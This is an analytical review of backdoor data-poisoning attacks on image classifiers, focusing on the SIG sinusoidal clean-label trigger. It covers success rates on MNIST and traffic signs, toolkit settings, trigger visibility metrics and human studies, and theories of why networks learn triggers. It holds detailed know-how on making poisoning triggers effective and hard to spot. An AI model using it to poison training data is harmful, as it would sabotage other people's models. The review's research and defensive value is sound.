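The supplementary material of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows the upper limit for the SIG stripes on CIFAR-10. With the stripes on half of the target class, a ResNet18 network had a clean accuracy of 93.64% and an ASR of 97.09%. With the stripes on the entire class, the ASR rose only to 98.27%, while clean accuracy fell to 84.48%. The same network trained without poison had an accuracy of 93.90%.

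The target class makes up a tenth of the test images. The 9.4-point fall in accuracy is about what we would expect if the network failed on all of them and did as well as usual on the rest. This is very probably the failure that Turner and colleagues saw when they poisoned a whole class in their own clean-label attack.

### Results on handwritten digits

The MNIST experiments date from 2019 and used a small convolutional network that reached 99% accuracy when trained on clean data. In the first experiment, the target was the digit 3, α was 0.3, and the training ramp had a strength of 30. The network classified clean digits almost perfectly but labelled most digits with the ramp as 3. Increasing the ramp's strength to 40 and 60 at test time raised the success rate further.

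Barni and colleagues then tried four other targets, varying α and the test strength but keeping the training strength at 30. Each figure in the table is the ASR averaged over all digits except the target.

| Target digit | α = 0.2, test strength 30 | α = 0.3, test strength 30 | α = 0.4, test strength 30 | α = 0.2, test strength 80 | α = 0.3, test strength 80 | α = 0.4, test strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
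| 2 | 77% | 71% | 85% | 93% | 92% | 97% |
| 4 | 23% | 67% | 69% | 44% | 90% | 92% |
| 7 | 28% | 49% | 70% | 55% | 87% | 90% |
| 9 | 67% | 73% | 91% | 89% | 92% | 99% |

The attack's success depended heavily on the target digit. At α = 0.2 with matching training and test strengths, the attack succeeded 77% of the time for the digit 2 and 23% for the digit 4. Raising the poisoning rate to α = 0.4 increased success for the digit 4 to 69%, and also raising the test strength to 80 increased it to 92%. Testing only one target digit could therefore give a misleading estimate of how well the attack works at α = 0.2.

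Increasing α usually raised the ASR, but for the digit 2 the ASR fell from 77% to 71% between α = 0.2 and α = 0.3. This drop has no obvious cause. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so a gap of a few points between two cells may well be chance. The larger patterns, such as the gain from a stronger test ramp, hold for every target.

Barni and colleagues concluded that their attack must corrupt about ten times as large a share of the images as a dirty-label attack, for which they cite a figure of 1–4%. But their α is a share of one class, and α = 0.2 on MNIST is only 2% of the whole training set. If the 1–4% refers to the whole training set, the two attacks poisoned similar numbers of images. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for a factor of ten, although clean labels do seem to make the attack harder in general, given that Turner and colleagues needed only 75 relabelled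 images on CIFAR-10.

### Results on traffic signs

Barni and colleagues tested the stripes on 16 classes of GTSRB: six speed limits, three prohibition signs, three danger signs and four mandatory signs. They used LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, which was about 98% accurate without an attack. They set α to 0.2, f to 6 and the training strength to 20, and tested each of four target signs with stripes of four strengths.

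| Target sign | Test strength 20 | Test strength 30 | Test strength 40 | Test strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h speed limit | 73% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| Another speed limit | 39% | 62% | 76% | 87% |
| Prohibition sign | 52% | 71% | 83% | 93% |
| Danger sign | 26% | 48% | 60% | 78% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 95% for every class, so the attack met its first aim. For each target, Barni and colleagues averaged the success rates for only seven of the 15 other signs, choosing those on which the attack worked best. The reported rates therefore look better than averages over all the victim classes would.

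This makes the table hard to compare with other results, including the paper's own MNIST results, which cover all the other digits. Assuming equal numbers of test images per sign, the 73% in the first cell would fall to 34% over all 15 signs if the attack never worked on the other eight, and would stay at 73% if it worked on them as well as on the best seven. For the danger sign at strength 20, the limits are 12% and 26%. Averaging the best seven classes is a fair way to show that a backdoor exists, but it overstates how well the attack works on a sign picked at random.

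Speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to turn into the 50 km/h sign, which did not surprise Barni and colleagues. These signs differ only in their numbers, so a network can easily confuse them. Some of the successes may be ordinary mistakes that happened because the stripes made the image harder to read. The paper doesn't report the same test on a network trained without poisoned data, which would show how many were.

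Unlike on MNIST, poisoning more of the target class did not help the attack much. Stronger stripes in training would have helped, but they would also have been easier to notice.

### Using a stronger trigger at test time

The practice of using a stronger trigger at test time goes back to the original SIG paper. Barni and colleagues reasoned that the training images are the ones an owner has time to inspect. The attacker can keep the stripes faint in those images and strengthen them once the network is in use.

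On traffic signs, the strength of the stripes mattered more than the poisoning rate. Raising the strength from 20 to 60 tripled the success rate for the danger sign, from 26% to 78%, and more than doubled it for the second speed-limit sign. The increase made much less difference for the 50 km/h sign, which already had a success rate of 73%. Barni and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the stripes but often needed a strong version of them to change its decision. This makes sense because a victim image still contains all the features of its real class, and the stripes have to outweigh them.

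The stripes that gave the highest success rates were easier to see. Stripes of strength 20 are hard to see, and they gave success rates between 26% and 73% on the best seven classes. The 93% success rate for the prohibition sign required stripes of strength 60, which brighten and darken the image by almost a quarter of the full range. Citing this experiment as a 93% success rate with a nearly invisible trigger would be wrong unless invisibility matters only in training.

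The idea of using a weaker trigger in training than at test time attracted little attention at first. In 2022, Wu and colleagues wrote that all existing attacks assumed exactly the same trigger in training and testing, although their own benchmark included SIG, which did not. They then varied the trigger's opacity in the Blended attack. A network trained with the attack's Hello Kitty picture at 10% opacity also responded to it at 20% and 30%, but a network trained at 30% did not respond readily to fainter versions. The effect therefore occurs mainly when the trigger is stronger at test time than in training, which is how Barni and colleagues had used it in SIG.

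In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote that the common belief was still that training and test triggers should match perfectly. They presented their paper as the first systematic study of what happens when the two differ.

### Two triggers in one network

An attacker can also target two classes, each with its own trigger. On MNIST, Barni and colleagues added the ramp to 40% of the 5s and the triangle to 40% of the 9s, with a strength of 30 in training and at test time. The network usually classified digits with the ramp as 5 and digits with the triangle as 9, and it still classified clean digits correctly.

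The network sometimes confused the two targets when the digit carried the ramp. Barni and colleagues suggested that the ramp and the triangle might be too similar. The formulas support this, since both triggers add the same values to one half of the image and the network can tell them apart only by the other half.

On traffic signs, they used triggers with different frequencies. The 50 km/h sign got stripes with f = 6 and the prohibition sign got wider stripes with f = 3, again with α = 0.2 and a training strength of 20. The table compares the results with those for networks that had only one target. All figures are averages over the seven most successfully attacked classes.

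| Target sign | Test strength | One target | Two targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h speed limit (f = 6) | 40 | 79% | 80% |
| 50 km/h speed limit (f = 6) | 60 | 83% | 90% |
| Prohibition sign (f = 6 alone, f = 3 with two targets) | 40 | 83% | 56% |
| Prohibition sign (f = 6 alone, f = 3 with two targets) | 60 | 93% | 67% |

Attack success for the 50 km/h sign did not fall when the network also contained a second backdoor. For the prohibition sign it fell by about 26 points, but the second backdoor may have little to do with this drop, because the frequency of that sign's sinusoid also changed.

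### How later toolkits set SIG

Most recent SIG results come from reimplementations of the attack, and the best known is in BackdoorBench. Wu and colleagues classify SIG there as a clean-label attack with a global, additive trigger that is the same in every image. This matches the original attack, but BackdoorBench uses different settings.

| Study | Dataset | Δ in training | Δ at test time | f | Share of target class poisoned |
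|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barni and colleagues | GTSRB, 16 classes | 20 | 20 to 60 | 6 | 20% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 40 | 40 | 6 | 1% to 100% |

BackdoorBench sets Δ to 40. In the 2019 paper, 40 was one of the strengths used for the ramp and for stripes at test time, but the training stripes always had a strength of 20. The documentation page for BackdoorBench's *attack.SIG* lists a single delta, so the standard version uses the same strength in training and testing. BackdoorBench results therefore describe an attack whose training stripes are twice as strong as those in the paper.

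The poisoning rates don't match either. Wu and colleagues tested global rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, which on CIFAR-10 are 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the target class. The α = 0.2 used in the original sign experiments would be a global rate of 2% on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues didn't test. On CIFAR-100, the two highest rates exceed the 1% limit for clean-label attacks.

Studies that build on the toolkit change the settings again. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) uses BackdoorBench code on versions of CIFAR where some classes have many more images than others. On the ten-class version, it returns to the original Δ = 20 but poisons 50% of the target class. On the 100-class version, it uses Δ = 40 and poisons 80%, because the attack needed these settings to succeed. Both experiments call the attack SIG and cite the 2019 paper, so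 readers can learn little from the name alone about how strong the stripes were or how many images carried them.

These studies vary every setting except the frequency f, which matters a good deal. Wu and colleagues varied f on CIFAR-10 with two networks and found that higher frequencies, which produce narrower stripes, worked better.

| Frequency f | ASR, ResNet18 | ASR, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 41.6% |
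| 2 | 83.2% | 74.9% |
| 3 | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 99.5% |

With f = 1, the picture brightens and darkens only once from left to right, which makes this pattern the closest of the five to a ramp. Its low success rate fits Barni and colleagues' observation that networks have trouble detecting a ramp in photographs. The lower rate at f = 3 also suggests that the wider stripes partly caused the prohibition sign's poor result in the two-target test. The ResNet18 networks in this comparison had a clean accuracy of only about 84.5%, the same as with stripes on the whole target class, so the figures are probably better evidence of which stripes a network can detect than of how well a practical attack would do.

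With f fixed at 6, the stripes are wider on larger images, because f is the number of waves per image. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so each wave covers about 5.3 columns. BackdoorBench uses the same setting on Tiny ImageNet, where the images are 64 pixels wide and each wave covers about 10.7 columns. A filter three pixels wide therefore spans over half a wave on CIFAR-10 but little more than a quarter of one on Tiny ImageNet.

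## How visible are the two triggers?

Researchers disagree about how visible SIG is. Barni and colleagues (2019) called their stripes on traffic signs almost invisible. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, wrote that people can easily spot them. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) still treats the stripes as an improvement in stealth and describes patches as visually salient.

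Wu, Sun and colleagues sort triggers into three groups: intense changes to a small area, such as the BadNets patch; moderate changes to the whole image, such as the Blended attack; and slight changes to the whole image, such as BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours. They call the first two groups visible and the third invisible. SIG changes the whole image, so it could belong to the second or third group, depending on the trigger strength Δ, which studies have set at values from 6 to 60. Visibility also depends on the picture under the trigger and on what the viewer can compare the altered image with.

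### Measuring the change to an image

The usual metrics compare an original image with its triggered copy. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, they are:

- **L1**, the total change: the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- **L2**, the Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which gives large changes extra weight.
- **L∞**: the largest change to any single value.
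- **PSNR**, the peak signal-to-noise ratio: the average squared change on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and 10 dB is a factor of ten in the squared change.
- **SSIM**, structural similarity: a comparison of brightness, contrast and structure, which equals 1 for identical images.

Tajalli and colleagues measured the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 in 2026. They did not measure SIG, but its formula gives the corresponding figures if we ignore clipping and rounding. For a 32×32 colour image with f = 6 and Δ = 20:

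1. The largest change, L∞, is 20/255 = 0.078.
2. The average size of the change is 12.57/255 = 0.0493. Multiplying by 3,072 colour values gives an L1 of 151.
3. The square of a sine wave averages ½ over full waves, so the average squared change is 0.0784²/2 = 0.00308. Multiplying by 3,072 gives 9.45, and the square root of that is an L2 of 3.07.
4. The PSNR is 10·log₁₀(1/0.00308) = 25.1 dB.

The table adds three other strengths of SIG, calculated in the same way, and two other triggers that Tajalli and colleagues measured.

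| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch (measured) | 13.2 | 2.84 | 0.811 | 25.8 dB |
| SIG, Δ = 6 (formula) | 45 | 0.92 | 0.024 | 35.6 dB |
| SIG, Δ = 20 (formula) | 151 | 3.07 | 0.078 | 25.1 dB |
| SIG, Δ = 40 (formula) | 303 | 6.15 | 0.157 | 19.1 dB |
| SIG, Δ = 60 (formula) | 454 | 9.22 | 0.235 | 15.6 dB |
| Blended (measured) | 230 | 4.92 | 0.191 | 21.0 dB |
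| BppAttack (measured) | 24.6 | 0.525 | 0.020 | 40.5 dB |

At Δ = 20, the patch and the stripes are nearly equal in L2 and PSNR. L1 is 11 times larger for the stripes, while L∞ is 10 times larger for the patch.

L1, L2 and L∞ compare the triggers differently because the stripes make many small changes and the patch makes a few large ones. The stripes alter 2,688 colour values by 0.056 on average. Assuming the usual 3×3 square, the patch alters 27 values by 0.49 on average. The stripes therefore change about 100 times as many values, each by about a ninth as much. L1 adds up the changes, so the stripes come out larger. L∞ measures only the largest change, so the patch comes out larger. L2 squares the changes before adding them. The patch's squared changes are about 85 times as large on average, which nearly cancels the factor of 100.

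L2 and PSNR both depend only on the squared pixel changes, so for images of a fixed size they are the same measurement on different scales. A tie on both is therefore no stronger evidence than a tie on one, and reporting both adds no information.

The patch probably has a higher SSIM than the SIG stripes. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared a 4×4 BadNets patch with Barni and colleagues' other trigger, the ramp, on six datasets. The PSNR was again almost equal, at 25.2 dB for the patch and 25.6 dB for the ramp, but the SSIM was 0.953 and 0.873 respectively. A patch leaves most of the image intact, whereas a ramp slightly alters the brightness nearly everywhere. The ramp changed brightness by 11.8 levels on average, close to the 12.6 of the SIG stripes at Δ = 20. The stripes also alter local contrast, so their SSIM may well be lower than the ramp's.

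### How strength and image size change the answer

Trigger strength largely explains why researchers disagree about how visible SIG is. At Δ = 20, the stripes change the image less than the Blended trigger on all four metrics in the table. At Δ = 40, the setting in BackdoorBench, their L1 and L2 are larger than Blended's, so they belong among the moderate triggers. At Δ = 60, which Barni and colleagues used only at test time, the average squared change is nine times that in their training images. A single visibility figure for SIG is therefore ambiguous unless it is labelled as describing the training images or the test images.

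In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) used much weaker stripes than the original SIG setting. In their example image, the sinusoid changed 951 of the 1,024 pixels, but by no more than 6 of 255 brightness levels. A patch on the same photograph changed only nine pixels, by up to 199 levels. With a peak of 6, the sinusoid's average squared change is about a ninth to a twelfth of the original setting's, which brings the stripes much closer to being invisible. In the attack they studied, the attacker changes only the labels, so the training images carry no trigger.

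Distances also depend on image size. Tajalli and colleagues measured an L1 of 230 for the Blended trigger on CIFAR-10 and 1,620 on Imagenette, which they resized to 80×80 pixels. The trigger was barely stronger on Imagenette, with a PSNR of 20.0 dB compared with 21.0 dB on CIFAR-10, but the larger images have more values to add up. L1 and L2 figures from datasets with different image sizes are not comparable unless someone divides them by the number of values. PSNR avoids this problem, but a small intense square and faint stripes can still have the same PSNR.

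A trigger's visibility also depends on the image it is added to. Wu, Sun and colleagues scored a colour-reducing trigger by how unevenly it distorts the edges in an image, where a higher score means a more noticeable change. Scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 on images with complex colours and from 0.38 to 0.49 on images dominated by one colour. Stripes should behave similarly, since they are easier to see against a clear sky than against leaves.

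### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran tested how well people could spot the patch and the stripes. They made a triggered copy of each of 25 German traffic sign images and asked 40 people which of the 50 images were genuine. They did this for each of five triggers, which gave 2,000 answers per trigger. The participants had first learned how each attack works and what its images look like.

| Trigger | Triggered images judged genuine | Genuine images judged triggered |
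|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| SIG stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| Reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 38.6% | 17.4% |

People recognised 97.3% of the striped signs and 91.3% of the patched ones. Trained viewers therefore found the stripes, if anything, easier to see than the patch, so it seems wrong to call them nearly invisible. But the paper doesn't give the strength of the stripes, so the result may not apply to Δ = 20. The viewers also knew what to look for, and half the images carried the trigger. An inspector who has never heard of SIG and sees one striped sign among a hundred might well attribute the stripes to a poor camera.

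The test also shows that a smaller distance does not guarantee that people will miss a trigger. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), which introduced a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass, compared it with SIG on 500 traffic-sign images. The reflections had a smaller L1, L2 and average squared change, and the paper presented this as evidence of greater stealth. But Nguyen and Tran's participants caught both triggers about equally often, though the two papers may have used different settings.

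Liu, Li and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 20 attacks and 1,526 completed questionnaires from computer science students at three institutions. Each questionnaire contained 20 images or pairs of images, and there were three versions. The first showed each suspect image beside its original, the second showed three clean images from the same dataset for reference, and the third showed no clean images.

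| What viewers could compare with | Altered images flagged, all attacks | Altered images flagged, patch attacks | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 75.9% | 92.7% | 5.2% |
| Three images from the same dataset | 62.2% | 89.0% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | about 90% | 23.7% |

Patches were the easiest kind of trigger to detect in all three settings. The main exception was a very small patch on a large image. People found the 4×4 BadNets square harder to spot on ImageNet photographs than on CIFAR-10 images, which the questionnaire enlarged to four times their size.

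The study covers the ramp but not the SIG stripes. It groups the ramp with five other changes to the whole image, and people flagged 72.9% of the images in that group when they could see the original and roughly half when they couldn't. These averages are a poor guide to either SIG trigger because the group is so mixed. It includes an Instagram filter that people flagged 98.6% of the time with the original and at most 39% without it.

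Liu, Li and colleagues concluded that people unfamiliar with a dataset are not easier to fool, because the third group flagged more altered images than the second. This conclusion seems too strong, because the third group flagged 5.7 percentage points more of the altered images but also 11.2 points more of the clean ones. Without a reference, people became more suspicious of images in general, but not better at telling altered images from clean ones.

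False alarms matter a great deal when few images are poisoned. If 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carried a patch and inspectors performed like the second group, they would flag about 445 patched images and some 6,200 clean ones. At that group's median pace of 66 seconds for 20 images, checking the whole training set would take about 46 hours. The inspectors would still probably discover the attack, since hundreds of the flagged images would have the same square in the same corner. Someone who checked only a hundred images would see one patched image on average, and might dismiss it.

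The same study compared the metrics with what people noticed, using rank correlations across all the attacks. A correlation of 1 would mean that a metric ranks the attacks exactly as people do.

| Metric | Beside the original | With three reference images | With no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| PSNR (sign reversed) | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
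| SSIM (sign reversed) | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

L2 and PSNR agree well with human judgement when people can see the original image, and both give the patch and the stripes nearly equal scores at Δ = 20. L1, which scores the stripes as far worse, agrees least. But an inspector of a poisoned training set rarely has the originals, and without them no metric correlates strongly with human judgement. The correlations were also weak among patches alone and among whole-image changes alone, so the metrics are least useful for comparing similar triggers.

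### Traces inside the network

An attack that is hard to see in the image may still be easy to find in the trained network. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, in the network's parameters and in its features, which are the numbers it computes just before the class scores. They ranked the traces by size within each dataset, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and averaged the ranks over several metrics.

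| Attack | Trace in the image | Trace in the features | Trace in the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack changed the image least of all ten attacks, but its traces inside the network were about as large as the patch's. Narcissus, a clean-label attack that computes its trigger by optimisation, changed the image a lot but left small traces inside the network. The patch changed the image less than the Blended trigger did but left larger traces inside. Viewers in the human studies caught about nine patches in ten, despite the patch's low image score of 0.37. That score comes from metrics like those above, which don't measure whether people notice the trigger.

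The clearest difference between the patch and Blended was in the channels of the last convolutional layer. A channel is the set of values that one filter produces across the image. Tajalli and colleagues calculated how much more the trigger changes each channel's activity in the backdoored network than in a clean one, then multiplied this by an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average was 16.2 for the patch and 3.7 for Blended. Across all four datasets, the patch's figure was 2.6 to 5.6 times Blended's.

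This fits what Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign networks, where a few groups of neurons responded only to the sticker. But part of the gap may come from the metric itself. A picture blended over the whole image lowers the ratio because it also disturbs a clean network, which a tiny patch hardly affects.

How well poisoned images separated from clean ones in the features depended on the dataset. Tajalli and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when the two groups form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. At the same 5% poisoning rate, the patch scored 0.51 and Blended 0.47 on CIFAR-10, but on Imagenette the patch scored 0.59 and Blended only 0.02. A defence that looks for separate clusters might therefore find both attacks on CIFAR-10 but miss Blended on Imagenette.

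Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, image metrics had an average correlation of −0.11 with feature metrics and −0.24 with parameter metrics. Both values could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals included zero when Tajalli and colleagues allowed for the fact that results from the same attack are related. The data support the claim that a small change to the image doesn't imply a small trace inside the network, but they don't establish that making a trigger fainter enlarges the trace.

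SIG was not among the ten attacks in the study. Blended is the most similar, since it also spreads a fixed pattern over the whole image, but it relabels its poisoned images and SIG does not. The two clean-label attacks, Narcissus and Grond, left smaller traces inside the network than Blended did, but both use optimised triggers, and Grond also requires the attacker to control the training. None of the three is similar enough to SIG to show how large a trace plain sinusoidal stripes leave.

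## Why does a classifier learn a trigger?

A classifier learns a trigger when responding to it is an easy way to reduce the training loss. Researchers call such a trigger a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the training labels but has nothing to do with the objects in the images. How well a trigger works as a shortcut depends on the labels of the poisoned images and on how much the pattern stands out from ordinary pictures.

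### When the labels are wrong

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) when the network gives an image's label a probability of p. A small increase in the labelled class's score reduces this loss by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Images that the network gets wrong therefore influence training much more than images it already classifies well, as Turner and colleagues point out.

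Suppose an attacker puts a white square on 500 CIFAR-10 images from the nine other classes and labels them all "airplane". During training, each image labelled "airplane" pushes the airplane score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to "airplane". A network that can already recognise frogs might give one of the mislabelled frogs a p of 1%, so 1 − p is 0.99. For an ordinary airplane that the network recognises with 99% confidence, 1 − p is 0.01. The mislabelled frog therefore pushes the airplane score up about 99 times as hard.

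The network can't reduce this loss by classifying all frogs as airplanes, because the other 4,944 frogs in the training set are labelled "frog". It could memorise each of the 500 poisoned images separately, or it could learn to output "airplane" whenever an image contains the white square, which all 500 share and hardly any others have. Learning this one rule removes most of the loss on the poisoned images. A high ASR on new images shows that the network learned the rule, since memorising training images wouldn't lead it to classify a new frog as an airplane.

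### When the labels are right

In a clean-label attack, the 500 poisoned images are airplanes with the label "airplane". The network can reduce the loss on them by learning to recognise airplanes, which it has to do anyway for the other 4,500. Once it can, 1 − p is close to zero, and learning the trigger would reduce the loss only slightly further.

Turner and colleagues tested this by putting the BadNets patch only on images of the target class. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one target class. Their own attack overcomes this by distorting the images, which makes the object hard to recognise and the patch useful again.

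There is another obstacle. A clean-label training set contains no striped frogs, so the loss doesn't depend on what the network does with one. A network that ignores the stripes and recognises every object would have almost no training loss and an ASR near zero. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved that a low training loss does lead to a successful attack under three conditions:

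- The trigger is nearly the same in every image.
- The trigger makes target-class images hard to recognise for a network trained on clean data.
- Poisoning changes the network's response to the trigger alone by about as much as its response to the trigger on a picture.

Under these conditions, the main term in their upper bound on the attack's failure rate is proportional to 1/α, where α is the class poisoning rate. Poisoning half as many images doubles that term. Their upper bound on clean errors contains the factor (4 − 2α)/(1 − α), which is about 4 when α is small, 6 at α = 0.5 and 22 at α = 0.9, and grows without limit as α approaches 1. Both bounds fit the lower and upper limits on α that experimenters found for SIG. But they don't predict SIG's success rate, because they are worst-case bounds and only the first condition clearly holds for SIG.

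The trigger's competition with the object helps explain why Barni and colleagues had to poison at least 20% of the target class. Other clean-label triggers need far fewer images, so competition isn't the whole explanation.

### Why some patterns stand out

*Checkerboard* offers an account of which fixed patterns are easy to distinguish from ordinary image content. A trigger stands out if natural images rarely differ from one another in the way that the trigger changes them. Making every pixel 10 levels brighter is a poor trigger, because photographs already differ in brightness by much more than that.

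The paper measures this with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the list of changes the trigger makes to the pixel values. Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how much each pixel varies from image to image and how closely each pair of pixels varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives the most weight to the combinations of pixels that vary least. The result is the squared ratio of the trigger's effect on a weighted sum of pixels to that sum's standard deviation across natural images, using the weights that make the ratio largest.

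An image of two neighbouring pixels is enough to show how this works. Suppose each pixel has a standard deviation of 50 levels, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Then

Σ = [2500, 2250; 2250, 2500]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. The table compares two triggers that both change each pixel by 10 levels.

| Trigger δ | What it changes | Size of the change | Natural standard deviation | Ratio | δᵀΣ⁻¹δ |
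|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+10, +10) | Average of the two pixels | 10 | 48.7 | 0.21 | 0.042 |
| (+10, −10) | Difference between them | 20 | 22.4 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The second trigger scores 19 times as high. Neighbouring pixels are often both bright or both dark, but they seldom differ much in brightness.

For a 32×32 colour image, Σ has 3,072 rows and columns, and estimating it requires a large set of images. *Checkerboard* instead assumes only that neighbouring pixels in natural images are usually alike. It also restricts the trigger to changes in brightness, which add the same value to red, green and blue. Apart from a term for the pattern's overall size, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ then becomes a sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The highest-scoring pattern is a chessboard of single pixels, in which every pixel differs as much as possible from the ones beside, above and below it.

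SIG scores much lower than the chessboard. For stripes with a peak of 1, the mean squared difference between horizontal neighbours is 2 sin²(πf/m), and vertical neighbours don't differ at all. With f = 6 and m = 32, this comes to 0.62 per pixel. The chessboard has a squared difference of 4 in each direction, or 8 per pixel, 13 times as much. The score grows with the square of the trigger strength, so the stripes would have to be about 3.6 times as strong to match the chessboard.

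The same calculation is consistent with several earlier results. It gives 0.02 for stripes with f = 1 and 0.44 for the narrower stripes with f = 5, which had a much higher ASR in BackdoorBench. For the ramp, which is hard for networks to detect in photographs, the value is only about 0.001. The calculation also fits the finding that a 3×3 patch of alternating black and white pixels worked better than a solid one.

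The weak contrast of the stripes is therefore a second reason why SIG needs so many poisoned images. With correct labels and 20 poisoned airplanes (0.4% of the class), the chessboard had an ASR of 95.7%, while SIG had an ASR of 0.36% with the same number of images and the same strength. Even a single airplane with the chessboard pattern gave an ASR of 74.4%, compared with 5.2% for a network trained without poison. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the competition argument, in which a network ignores any trigger it doesn't need. A network can evidently learn a sufficiently distinctive pattern even when the object already explains the label.

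### A test of eight patterns

A network may not learn a pattern even if the pattern is easy to separate from natural images. *Checkerboard* tests learning separately by training networks on eight patterns under the same conditions. Each network is a ResNet-18 trained with one pattern added to 20 airplane images from CIFAR-10 at a strength of 10, then tested with that pattern at the same strength. The success rates are averages of five runs. The middle column gives the neighbour difference per pixel, calculated as above and ignoring the edges of the image.

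| Pattern | Squared neighbour difference | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, different in each colour | 1.3 | 0.6% |
| Each pixel randomly lighter or darker | 4 | 4.2% |
| Chessboard of 2×2 blocks | 4 | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 4 | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 4 | 84.0% |
| Chessboard of single pixels | 8 | 95.7% |
| Computed from CIFAR-10, colours free to differ | – | 10.2% |
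| Computed from CIFAR-10, same in all colours | – | 93.5% |

The account fits the two extremes. Random noise has the least contrast between neighbours and the lowest ASR, and the chessboard has the most contrast and the highest ASR.

The formula predicts attack success poorly at intermediate values. Four patterns have the same neighbour difference of about 4, but their success rates range from 4% to 84%. Horizontal and vertical stripes are equivalent under the formula, yet their success rates differ by 26 percentage points. The random pattern may succeed so rarely because it is irregular. The stripes and the chessboard each repeat across nearly the whole pattern, apart from swapping light and dark, so one small first-layer filter can detect each of them at any position. No single filter of that size matches a random pattern throughout.

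The 10.2% ASR fits the account least well. The experimenters estimated Σ from all 50,000 training images and searched for the pattern with the largest δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, letting the three colours differ. If this quantity determined success, that pattern should have worked best. When they required the pattern to be the same in all colours, the search produced something close to a chessboard and the ASR rose to 93.5%. The search doesn't guarantee the best possible pattern, and inverting so large a matrix magnifies small errors. Even so, much of the success seems to depend on restricting the pattern to brightness, and that restriction comes from a judgement about what networks detect reliably, not from the formula.

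The ASR also depends on the network, even when the trigger is equally distinctive. With the same chessboard on 20 images, the ASR ranged from 98.8% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to 35.8% for a small vision transformer. *Checkerboard* suggests that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, which is plausible because the transformer's clean accuracy was also about 12 points lower.

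### Theories of dirty-label attacks

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) reached the low-variance idea independently in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, a theoretical study of attacks that change the labels. They concluded that the best trigger shifts an image in the direction where clean images become rare fastest. If clean images don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily faint. The corner of an MNIST image comes close to this case because it is always dark, which helps to explain why a single bright pixel worked so well for Gu and colleagues.

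Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that the most effective trigger direction for a simple linear classifier is the one in which the data vary least. They found the same tendency in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the images poisoned. This seems to conflict with the 10.2% above. One possible explanation is that a network has to learn even an obscure cue to fit wrong labels, but can ignore it when the labels are correct.

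Flynn and colleagues also found that a trigger can be too strong in training. For the linear classifier, the weight that training gives to the trigger has the form

h(Δ) = AΔ/(B + CΔ²)

where Δ is the trigger strength in training and A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The weight rises at first, peaks at Δ = √(B/C) and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that a small weight is enough to remove their loss. To add 10 to the target's score, for example, a trigger of strength 100 needs a weight of only 0.1, while one of strength 20 needs 0.5. If the attacker then tests both classifiers at strength 20, the first adds 2 to the score and the second adds 10.

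The ResNet-18 behaved this way with a 2×2 corner patch. When the test strength stayed fixed, the ASR rose with the training strength, peaked and then fell. The same mechanism could explain why a network trained on the Hello Kitty picture at 30% opacity responded poorly to fainter versions. It also suggests why training on weak stripes and testing with strong ones, as SIG does, works better than the reverse.

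Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, asked how strong a trigger must be when the attacker can poison only a small share π of the images. They compared a linear classifier with one that can also learn one new feature, the square of a weighted sum of the pixels. Training gives this feature no weight when the images are clean, but turns it into a trigger detector when some are poisoned.

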